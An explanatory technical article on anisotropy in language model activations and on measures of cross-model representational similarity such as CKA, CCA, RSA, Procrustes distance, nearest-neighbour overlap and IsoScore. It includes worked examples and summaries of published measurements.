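# Anisotropy and cross-model similarity in language model activations

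## Residual activations and how two models' activations are compared

At every stage of its computation, a language model represents each small piece of a text as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. Within a single model, they tend to be spread unevenly across the available directions, which researchers call anisotropy. Many of the vectors share a common offset, or most of their variation falls along a few directions. In separate work, researchers compare activations between models to test whether two texts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in another.

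Anisotropy and cross-model similarity are hard to treat separately because anisotropy distorts the comparison between models. A shared offset, or one direction with a very large spread, can greatly change a similarity score regardless of the rest of the vectors. Published scores for comparable models range from about 0.2 to about 0.9, partly because the vectors differ and partly because researchers chose different formulas and settings.

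A reliable measure of similarity between models has practical uses. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) lists detecting illegally reused models, making model selection easier, and knowing whether findings about one model's internals apply to others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) relies on such measures for a larger claim, that networks trained on different data, even on images and on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

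### From text to a matrix

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer $\ell$ a token's vector is

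$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} (a_j + m_j),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $a_j$ and $m_j$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $j$. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own: apart from a normalisation step, every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and returns its output through another. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

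From here on, an activation is the vector for one token at one layer. To compare two models, a researcher picks $n$ inputs, records one activation per input at a chosen layer of the first model, and stacks them as the rows of an $n \times d$ activation matrix $X$. For example, 1,000 sentences and a model of width 4,096 give a 1,000 × 4,096 matrix. The second model gives an $n \times d'$ matrix $Y$. Row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ must come from the same input.

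### Why the columns do not match

The columns do not correspond in this way. The two models often have different widths, in which case one matrix can't be subtracted from the other. Equal widths would not help much, because a transformer can do exactly the same job in a rotated coordinate system. If we apply an orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation or reflection) to whatever each layer adds to the residual stream, and undo it with $R^\top$ wherever a layer takes its input from the stream, every layer receives the same input as before and the model's predictions stay the same. But every activation $x$ becomes $Rx$, which changes practically every number in it.

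In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested random rotations on a transformer with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. Standard normalisation has a separate learned scale for each coordinate, so they first replaced it with a version that has a single scale. Randomly rotating the trained weights then raised the loss, which was about 3.02 nats, by much less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds. They also trained models from scratch with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers, in one case a different rotation at every connection, and these models matched the ordinary one to within noise.

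Elhage and colleagues report in the same paper that some coordinates carry extreme values in ordinarily trained models, which should not happen if the coordinate system were arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. So a model can have a few special coordinates, but this gives no reason to expect coordinate 7 of one model to correspond to coordinate 7 of another.

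A useful score therefore has to ignore rotations, but researchers disagree about whether it should also ignore stretching. Normalisation aside, the weight-rewriting trick works with any invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. By that reasoning, the spread along a direction is meaningless and a score should ignore it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue against this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching changes what a network learns, whereas rotation does not. Separately trained networks also develop similar directions of greatest variance, and a score that ignored stretching would discard this similarity. The argument about training applies to plain gradient descent; with Adam, learning is only approximately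 unaffected by rotation. Still, the view has been largely accepted, and most recent comparisons use scores that ignore rotation and keep relative spread.

Klabunde and colleagues add two more differences to ignore, a uniform change of scale and a shift of all vectors by the same amount. They are less sure about ignoring shifts, because a shift can change the output of a final layer that has no bias term, and they ran their comparison both ways.

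### The measures

Most measures get round the mismatch of columns by comparing relations among inputs. First centre both matrices, that is, subtract from each column its mean. Then form

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top.$$

Entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the first model's activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. Both matrices are $n$ by $n$ even if the models have different widths, and rotating a model's activations by $R$ doesn't change its matrix, since $(XR)(XR)^\top = XX^\top$.

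Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, sums, and normalises:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, gives the geometric reading: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, each treated as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation, uniform scale and, through the centring, a shared offset. It does not ignore stretching. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite it as

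$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the pattern of values that the inputs take along the $i$-th principal direction of $X$ (scaled to length 1), $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along that direction, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the same for $Y$. The weights are products of variances, so if one direction in each model holds 90 per cent of the variance, CKA is close to the squared correlation between those two directions, and the thousands of other coordinates have little effect. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* derives how CKA responds to a large class of simple transformations. CKA is also biased upward when there are few inputs, and a debiased estimator removes this bias.

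Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience and is more forgiving. Choose a dissimilarity $\delta$, such as Euclidean or cosine distance, compute it for all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of inputs in each model, and take the rank correlation of the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\{\delta(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{\delta(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\big).$$

The comparison uses only the order of the pairs from closest to farthest. An offset shared by all of a model's activations has no effect when the distance $\delta$ is Euclidean, but it does affect cosine distance unless the researcher has centred the data first.

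Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes the other side in the dispute about stretching. It looks for a direction in each model such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual score is the mean of these correlations,

$$\bar\rho_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,w_i'} \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\ Yw_i'),$$

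with $p$ the smaller width. It ignores every invertible linear map, so a direction with a ten-thousandth of the variance counts as much as one with half. There is a worse difficulty. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score with this invariance stops distinguishing between full-rank activation matrices once the width reaches the number of inputs. A model of width 4,096 needs well over 4,096 inputs before CCA is informative. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) tries to repair this by keeping only enough principal directions to explain a fixed share of the variance, commonly 99 per cent, and running CCA on those. It ignores invertible maps only as long as they leave the retained directions alone.

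The choice of similarity measure can make a large difference. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting points and checked how often each measure matched a layer to its counterpart in another copy. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent for mean CCA and 9.9 per cent for mean SVCCA. These figures don't carry over directly to language models. On transformer encoders, where all layers have the same width, every measure tested achieved non-trivial accuracy, and one version of CCA was among the best.

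Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for the best rotation explicitly and reports the misfit that remains:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\,\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}.$$

The second form assumes centred matrices scaled to $\lVert X\rVert_F = \lVert Y\rVert_F = 1$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of singular values. If the widths differ, columns of zeros pad the narrower matrix. The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect match to $\sqrt 2$ for the worst. It does not change under rotation, and centring and scaling the matrices remove the effects of offset and overall scale. Fitting any linear map, rather than only a rotation, gives a looser test.

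All of these use every pair of inputs, including pairs with nothing to do with each other. Huh and colleagues doubt that this is wanted: it may not matter how far apart two models place an orange and Bill Gates. Their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend towards alignment, and they turned to mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input $i$, let $S_X(i)$ and $S_Y(i)$ be the sets of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the two models. Then

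$$m_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour overlap does not depend on distances, the order within the neighbour sets, or anything outside them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that its expected value for unrelated activations is $k/(n-1)$. Jaccard similarity instead divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two sets. Two models that share five of ten neighbours score 0.5 on mutual overlap and 0.33 on Jaccard similarity, so it helps to check which one a paper used.

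No experiment can settle which of these measures is right, because there is no general ground truth for how similar two models are. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 measures, therefore uses special cases where the order of similarity should be known, such as groups of models trained on correct or scrambled labels.

### Four inputs by hand

Suppose model A has two coordinates, model B has three, and both have processed the same four words. The numbers are invented.

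| Input | Model A | Model B | A, centred | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (8, 4) | (9, 3, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 1, 0) |
| dog | (8, 2) | (6, 1, 2) | (2, −1) | (1, −1, 1) |
| Paris | (4, 4) | (4, 1, 0) | (−2, 1) | (−1, −1, −1) |
| Rome | (4, 2) | (1, 3, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−4, 1, 0) |

The column means are (6, 3) for A and (5, 2, 1) for B, and subtracting them gives the last two columns. The inner products of the centred rows are

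$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 5&3&-3&-5\\ 3&5&-5&-3\\ -3&-5&5&3\\ -5&-3&3&5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 17&3&-5&-15\\ 3&3&-1&-5\\ -5&-1&3&3\\ -15&-5&3&17\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying entry by entry and summing gives 456. The squared entries of $K$ sum to 272 and those of $L$ to 1,184, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{456}{\sqrt{272\times 1184}} \approx 0.80.$$

This example uses squared Euclidean distances to compute the overlap with $k=1$. In A, cat and dog are 4 apart, as are Paris and Rome, and every other pair is at least 16 apart. In B, the closest pair is dog and Paris, at 8, while cat is 14 from dog and Rome is 14 from Paris. Cat's nearest neighbour is dog in both models and Rome's is Paris, but the nearest neighbours of dog and Paris differ between the models. Two of the four words therefore keep the same nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.50.

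The other measures, on the same eight vectors, disagree further:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.00 |
| CKA formula without centring | 0.95 |
| Linear CKA | 0.80 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, keeping 90 per cent of the variance | 0.50 |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | 0.25 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.54 |

The CCA score is uninformative because any model A would score 1. After centring, four inputs allow only three independent patterns, and B's three coordinates cover all of them. SVCCA at 90 per cent keeps two of B's three directions, one of which correlates perfectly with a direction in A and the other with nothing in A. At 99 per cent it keeps all three, and the score returns to 1. The RSA score is low largely because of one pair, dog and Paris, which is tied for farthest apart in A but is the closest pair in B. CKA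 gives that pair little weight because both words are near the centre of B.

The uncentred score of 0.95 is a small example of the effect of a shared offset. All eight vectors have large positive averages, and the formula counts that as agreement. An offset can also distort nearest neighbours. By cosine similarity on the raw vectors, cat's nearest neighbour in A is Rome, because (8, 4) and (4, 2) point in the same direction. Four inputs are also far too few for any of these scores to mean much. Averaged over all ways of shuffling B's rows, CKA would still be 0.47 and the overlap 0.33, so raw scores should be compared with null baselines of this kind.

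### What a comparison has to fix

A published similarity score depends on the texts used as well as the formula. Klabunde and colleagues compared eleven base models of about seven billion parameters on Winogrande, a set of commonsense fill-in-the-blank sentences, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The pattern of which models resembled each other had a correlation of only 0.34 on average between the two datasets. For example, GPT-J looked ordinary by Procrustes on Winogrande but stood out as dissimilar on HumanEval. The pattern also changed when the texts stayed the same and the measure changed. Across four measures, the average rank correlation between patterns was 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval, even though all four were unaffected by the same transformations.

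A text of thirty tokens yields thirty activations per layer, so a comparison that uses one row per text must pick one activation or combine them. In a model that predicts the next token, each activation depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Klabunde and colleagues use the last token and argue that its activation should mean similar things across models, since every model predicts the next token from it. When Huh and colleagues compared captions in language models with the matching pictures in vision models, averaging over all the caption's tokens gave a strong signal, but using the last token alone did not. The last token did nearly as well as the average when they wrapped the caption in a prompt that ended by asking what the image showed. These results are compatible with Klabunde and colleagues' argument, because the last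 token of a bare caption mostly serves to predict whatever comes next, which may have little to do with the picture.

Huh and colleagues also cut off values above the 95th percentile, because transformers have coordinates with extreme values, and scaled each vector to length 1 before searching for neighbours. Papers tend to describe steps like these in an appendix, but they can affect which inputs count as neighbours.

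Comparisons also differ in which layers they use. Some use only the last layer. Others, like that of Huh and colleagues, score every pair of layers and report the maximum, which gives deeper models more chances at a high score. Reporting the scores for all pairs is more informative. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) does this using debiased CKA for Pythia, a family of models of many sizes trained on the same data. Within the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the layers fell into three blocks: the first three layers, the final layer, and everything between. Scores were relatively high within a block and low across blocks, so a mismatch of a layer or two near a boundary can make similar models look different. Early layers were similar across model sizes, but the middle layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter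 model scored low against every other Pythia model with a billion parameters or more, so models from the same family don't always have similar activations.

The last difficulty is that two models' tokenizers may split the same text differently, so the rows of their activation matrices may not correspond. One tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" while another produces "unhapp" and "iness". A longer text can become 30 tokens in one model and 34 in the other, and row 12 of the first matrix then belongs to a different stretch of text from row 12 of the second. Taking only the final token, or the average over all tokens, avoids the problem but leaves only one row per text. Aligning the two tokenizations gives more rows but takes more computation. One way is to keep only the positions where tokens from both models end at the same character, which in the example is the end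 of the word. The tokens can start at different characters because, in a next-token predictor, the activation at a token depends on all the text up to and including that token. Another way is to average the activations of all tokens inside each word, which keeps every word but mixes vectors computed partway through the word with vectors computed at its end.

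## Average cosine between random tokens as a measure of anisotropy

In the four-word example, a shared offset inflated the uncentred CKA score. Researchers usually check for such an offset in a real model's activations by averaging the cosine similarity between the activations of random pairs of tokens. If the activations pointed equally in all directions, the average would be zero.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) introduced the measure as a baseline for studying how much a word's vector changes with its sentence. Suppose the vectors for "dog" in two different sentences have a cosine of 0.95. If random words average zero, this suggests that context hardly matters. But if random words average 0.99, the two "dog" vectors are less alike than those of two unrelated words typically are. Ethayarajh therefore measured the average cosine between random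 words at every layer and subtracted it from the similarity between occurrences of the same word.

The models were ELMo, a recurrent network with two hidden layers, and BERT and GPT-2, transformers with twelve layers each. The sentences came from shared tasks on sentence similarity, where the same words appear in many contexts. Each average cosine was computed from 1,000 randomly sampled word vectors. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. The average also generally rose in higher layers of BERT and ELMo, though it was much higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last. It was near zero only in ELMo's input layer, which builds word vectors from characters without any context.

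Ethayarajh interpreted these averages to mean that the vectors for all words lie in a narrow cone, and that the higher the average, the narrower the cone. Ethayarajh also suggested that anisotropy is inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it, because nearly all the hidden layers had higher averages than the input layers. Subtracting the baseline showed that words in the same GPT-2 sentence were no more similar to each other than randomly chosen words, although their raw cosines were high.

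### What the number measures

Suppose each activation is a shared offset $\mu$ plus a variation $v$ that averages to zero and is independent from one token to the next. Let $m = \lVert\mu\rVert^2$ be the squared length of the offset and $s = \mathbb{E}\lVert v\rVert^2$ the mean squared length of the variation. For two tokens $x = \mu + v$ and $y = \mu + w$,

$$x\cdot y = m + \mu\cdot w + v\cdot\mu + v\cdot w.$$

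The last three terms average to zero, so the expected inner product is $m$. The expected squared length of an activation is $m+s$. If lengths don't vary much from token to token, dividing one by the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}\cos(x,y) \approx \frac{m}{m+s}.$$

The average cosine is 0.5 when the offset and the variation are equally large ($m = s$), and 0.99 when $m = 99s$. Conversely, an average cosine $c$ implies $m/s = c/(1-c)$. For GPT-2's 0.6, the squared length of the offset is therefore 1.5 times that of the variation, and variation between tokens makes up 40 per cent of the total squared length. A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, so "narrow cone" describes GPT-2's last layer much better than its middle ones.

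Subtracting the mean activation sets $m$ to zero, and the average cosine falls to about zero in both examples. In a sample of $n$ activations, the centred vectors sum to zero, so the average inner product between different tokens is exactly $-s/(n-1)$, where $s$ is now the mean squared length of the centred vectors. Centring does not change the distance between any two tokens, so a cloud with an average cosine of 0.99 can have exactly the same shape as one with an average of zero.

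The assumption about lengths is only there for convenience. For any two activations drawn independently,

$$\mathbb{E}\cos(x,y) = \Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} \Big\rVert^2,$$

that is, the squared length of the average activation after scaling each one to length 1. The random-pair cosine therefore depends only on the average direction. (A single coordinate with very large values can produce most of that average, a case for the next section.)

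Averaging activations over the tokens of a text before comparing texts inflates the average cosine. If the variations of the $T$ tokens are independent, averaging keeps the whole offset but reduces the variation from $s$ to $s/T$. With $m=s$ and 100 tokens, the expected cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Tokens from one text are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but cosines between averaged vectors are still not comparable with Ethayarajh's figures for single words.

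### Offset and uneven spread

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) argue in *IsoScore* that the random-pair cosine does not measure isotropy. Mathematically, a distribution is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, wherever its mean lies. The disagreement is as much about the definition of isotropy as about the measure. Under the broader definition of anisotropy used here, the random-pair cosine detects a shared offset but misses high-variance directions.

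Their alternative, IsoScore, starts from the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ along the principal directions. It scales this list to length $\sqrt d$, calling the result $\hat\lambda$, and measures its distance from a list of ones, which is what perfectly even variances would give:

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert\hat\lambda - \mathbf 1\rVert}{\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}}, \qquad \mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{\big(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\big)^2-d}{d(d-1)}.$$

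The expression is less complicated than it looks. Multiplying out the squared distance and substituting gives

$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{d-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

PR is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. If the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions and is zero elsewhere, PR equals $k$. IsoScore rescales PR to be 0 when all the variance lies in one direction and 1 when it is spread evenly over all $d$ directions.

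Two hypothetical clouds of 1,000-dimensional activations show how much the measures can differ. Cloud A has a variance of 1 in every direction and an offset with a squared length of 99,000. Cloud B has no offset, and its variance is 9,000 along one direction and 1 along each of the others.

| Measure | A, raw | A, centred | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-pair cosine | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean-norm ratio | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
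| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Participation ratio | 1.02 | 1,000 | 1.23 |
| Share of the first principal component | 99% | 0.1% | 90% |
| RankMe | 331 | 1,000 | 737 |

By random-pair cosine, A is extremely anisotropic and B is perfectly isotropic. IsoScore reverses the verdict. Most pairs in B do have cosines far from zero, but about as many are negative as positive, and they cancel in the average. The participation ratio avoids this cancellation because it depends on squared inner products: for centred activations, $1/\mathrm{PR}$ is the mean of $(v\cdot w)^2$ divided by $s^2$. Rudman and colleagues give a smaller example, a two-dimensional cloud centred at zero whose coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. Its random-pair cosine is about 0.01 and its IsoScore 0.216. (They report one minus the absolute average cosine, so that 1 means isotropic, and their figure for this cloud reads 0.990.)

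The mean-norm ratio divides the length of the mean activation by the mean length of the activations. When the activations have roughly equal lengths, the ratio is approximately $\sqrt{m/(m+s)}$, where $m$ is the squared length of the mean activation and $s$ is the total variance around it. This is the square root of the average cosine between random pairs, so the ratio measures the same property. It also takes less computation.

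The other three measures depend on whether the researcher centres the data first. Ethayarajh also used the share of the first principal component as a baseline, computed as the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. On raw data, this formula counts an offset as one very strong direction. An offset affects the participation ratio in the same way, which is why the ratio's standard definition uses the covariance. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' outputs are, computes the participation ratio on centred embeddings because the mean direction otherwise dominates the spectrum.

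RankMe is an effective rank based on entropy. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, use the same formula on weight matrices. Divide each singular value $\sigma_k$ of the matrix by their sum to get shares $p_k$ (plus a tiny constant for numerical safety), and compute

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

This gives 737 effective dimensions for cloud B, whereas the participation ratio gives 1.23, because the 999 weak directions account for most of the sum of singular values but only a tenth of the variance. Some papers compute the entropy over variances instead, which would reduce 737 to about 2.8, so an "effective rank" is hard to interpret without its formula.

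The two kinds of anisotropy distort different comparisons between models. An offset like cloud A's affects cosine comparisons of uncentred vectors but not linear CKA, so a high random-pair cosine is a reason to distrust those cosine comparisons. A low participation ratio is a reason to distrust CKA, because a dominant direction like cloud B's would determine nearly the whole score.

Rudman and colleagues applied IsoScore to GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT on Wikipedia text. Every layer scored below 0.18, and the scores for GPT and GPT-2 corresponded to about one evenly used dimension. They found no significant fall in IsoScore from early to late layers. The steep rise in average cosine that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2 therefore probably reflects an offset that grows relative to the variation, without a matching change in how unevenly the variation spreads.

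Their random-pair cosines, averaged over 250,000 pairs, were much closer to zero than those in earlier studies. They attribute the difference to sampling noise in studies that used as few as 1,000 pairs. This is hard to accept because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so an average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Differences in the texts, or in how each study prepared the vectors, seem more likely causes.

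IsoScore can also be too low when the number of sampled tokens $n$ is not much larger than the model's width $d$. For perfectly isotropic activations, the participation ratio of the sample is about $d/(1+d/n)$ rather than $d$. A model of width 4,096 would score about 0.55 on 5,000 tokens even if its true IsoScore were 1. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) introduces IsoScore\*, which gives a more stable estimate by mixing the sample's covariance with one from a larger set of activations. Without that mixing, the two scores are the same.

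### Measurements from 2026

Measurements of the offset in code models can be used to check the derivation. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) measured the random-pair cosine and the mean-norm ratio at every layer of three models, using 10,000 random pairs of programs. If the derivation is right, the square of the mean-norm ratio should be close to the random-pair cosine.

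| Model | Random-pair cosine, range over layers | Mean-norm ratio, range over layers | Mean-norm ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 |

The fit is accurate to within about 0.02. Diera and colleagues interpret the scores as severe anisotropy and centre all their data before comparing programming languages. Centring is sensible, but each vector here is an average over all tokens of a program, and the averaging accounts for part of the severity. Program length also varies, from about 280 characters for the average Python solution to about 1,700 for Rust, and longer programs average over more tokens. Diera and colleagues therefore also limit their language comparisons to programs of 200 to 800 characters.

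The most extreme figure comes from Mamba, a state-space model without attention that reads a text by updating a fixed-size internal state at each token. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) found an average cosine of 0.9999 between the raw final states that a 130-million-parameter Mamba model reached on different sentences. By the formula above, the squared length of the offset is about 10,000 times that of the variation. A classifier trained on these states to recognise grammatical sentences put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class, which Wagh and Singh attribute to the nearly constant input.

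Wagh and Singh's other results suggest that the offset does not destroy the information. On a sentiment task, a classifier trained on the same kind of final state reached 79.0 per cent accuracy in a single run, compared with 84.4 per cent for the average of the model's token outputs. Differences in the fourth decimal place can still be usable, particularly after centring and rescaling. They also argue that the anisotropy belongs to the raw state and not to Mamba as a whole, because the averaged token outputs for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of only 0.453. Ten sentences are too few to support this claim, and on 1,500 sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark, the same averaged outputs had an average cosine of 0.9966. Many pairs in such a benchmark are related, which raises the figure, but probably not by that much.

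In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) measured the anisotropy of single-token activations with both random-pair cosine and IsoScore. They ran sentences in 30 languages through nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and correlated each measure with the amount of web text available in each language. In the final layer of all nine models, languages with less text tended to have higher cosines and lower IsoScores. The rank correlation between amount of text and cosine ranged from −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B to −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B.

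The two measures gave different results in the middle layers. Halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with data size was −0.93 for cosine and 0.06 for IsoScore. Languages with little text thus had relatively larger offsets there, but their variation was about as evenly spread as that of other languages. Both tokens in a pair came from the same language, so the offset includes anything that marks a token as belonging to that language. A high cosine for a language such as Wolof may partly reflect the model representing it separately from other languages, which isn't necessarily a defect.

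Meyer and Buys then trained the models further on ten African languages, in some runs adding a penalty for high average cosine. For Qwen3 8B, the penalty lowered the final layer's cosine by 0.691 relative to the original model and left IsoScore unchanged to three decimal places. For Llama 3.1 8B, cosine fell by 0.202 and IsoScore by 0.003. A penalty on low IsoScore\* instead raised Llama's IsoScore by 0.027 and lowered its cosine by only 0.049. Training can change one measure and barely change the other, which is stronger evidence than the correlations gave that the two capture different properties.

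The measures can also agree. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models and found that effective rank and average cosine changed together across the models' unembedding matrices, the weights that turn final activations into predictions. Their effective-rank formula does not centre the data, so a shared offset lowers the rank and raises the cosine, as in raw cloud A.

### Whether transformers must be anisotropic

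The older explanation for the offset is that training on next-token prediction repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare tokens away from the current context, and because the pushes are similar, the vectors drift together. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* by measuring models that have no rare tokens, or no words at all.

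Language models that read characters or bytes have small vocabularies with few rare items, yet every one tested had a substantial average cosine between random tokens in at least one layer. Those that also predict characters or bytes tended to have higher values than those that predict words or word fragments. The speech transformers wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper had averages of at least 0.2 in every layer. Among image transformers, BEiT and DeiT had clearly raised values in some layers, ViT had low values throughout, and MiT was close to isotropic. Most image networks built from convolutions instead of attention were also isotropic, with ResNet-50 as the exception.

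Godey and colleagues also tested a single untrained transformer block with BERT's initial weights. They fed it random embeddings with an artificial offset, and the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs at every offset size. Larger offsets also made attention sharper, meaning that each token took most of its information from fewer others. They propose that training favors sharp attention and that the model's vectors drift because drift produces it.

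These experiments are strong evidence that rare tokens aren't the only cause of anisotropy, but much weaker evidence that anisotropy is inherent to transformers. A raised cosine in at least one layer is an easy criterion to meet, and two transformers, MiT and ViT, barely meet it. The 2023 version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, concluded more cautiously that anisotropy might be inherent. Mamba's high cosines suggest that attention isn't necessary for anisotropy either, although one small model is weak evidence.

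Godey and colleagues also question whether a shared offset is always responsible. For each model they correlated the length of the mean activation with the average cosine across layers, and for several models, including GPT-2, HuBERT and the smaller Whisper, the correlation was not significant. This test can't rule out an offset. The average cosine depends on $m/(m+s)$, and activations often grow from layer to layer, so the cosine can fall even as the mean gets longer if the variation grows faster. They should have correlated the average cosine with the mean-norm ratio instead.

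Machina and Mercer (2024) reported in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that some Pythia models are close to isotropic. These models are ordinary transformers trained to predict the next token, and their vocabulary includes many rare tokens, so neither attention nor rare tokens make anisotropy unavoidable. Godey and colleagues' results remain good evidence of a tendency toward anisotropy, but that tendency depends on how a model is built and trained.

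In Kulkarni and colleagues' models, larger batches consistently raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, while weakening weight decay, which keeps weights small, substantially lowered it. The last layer's activations varied much less across the same training settings. The largest model had 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, so the pattern may not hold at the scale of current models.

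Word frequency may still contribute. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue that the structure of language favours a few directions, and that frequent words hide some of the remaining variety because their vectors stay within a small region. They tracked input embeddings across training checkpoints. In Pythia and SmolLM2, which predict the next token, more frequent tokens strayed less from their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5. In EuroBERT, which fills in masked words and trains on a balanced mix of languages, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. Because EuroBERT differs in both objective and data, it's unclear from this comparison which of them weakens the effect.

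## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

The offset behind a high random-pair cosine could lie across all of a model's coordinates or in just one of them. To find out, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Averaging term $i$ over many random pairs gives the contribution of coordinate $i$, and the $d$ contributions add up to the random-pair cosine.

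Suppose a model's activations have 768 coordinates. One equals 100 at every token, and the other 767 vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The offset has squared length 10,000 and the variation about 767, so the random-pair cosine is 10,000/10,767, or about 0.93, all of it due to the one constant coordinate. Nearly every pair has a cosine between 0.92 and 0.94, and the differences between pairs come from the other 767 coordinates.

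If the special coordinate is instead 100 at half of the tokens and −100 at the rest, the average cosine is 0, but each pair's cosine is close to 0.93 if the signs match and −0.93 if they differ. A coordinate can therefore affect which pairs look alike without raising the average cosine, or the reverse.

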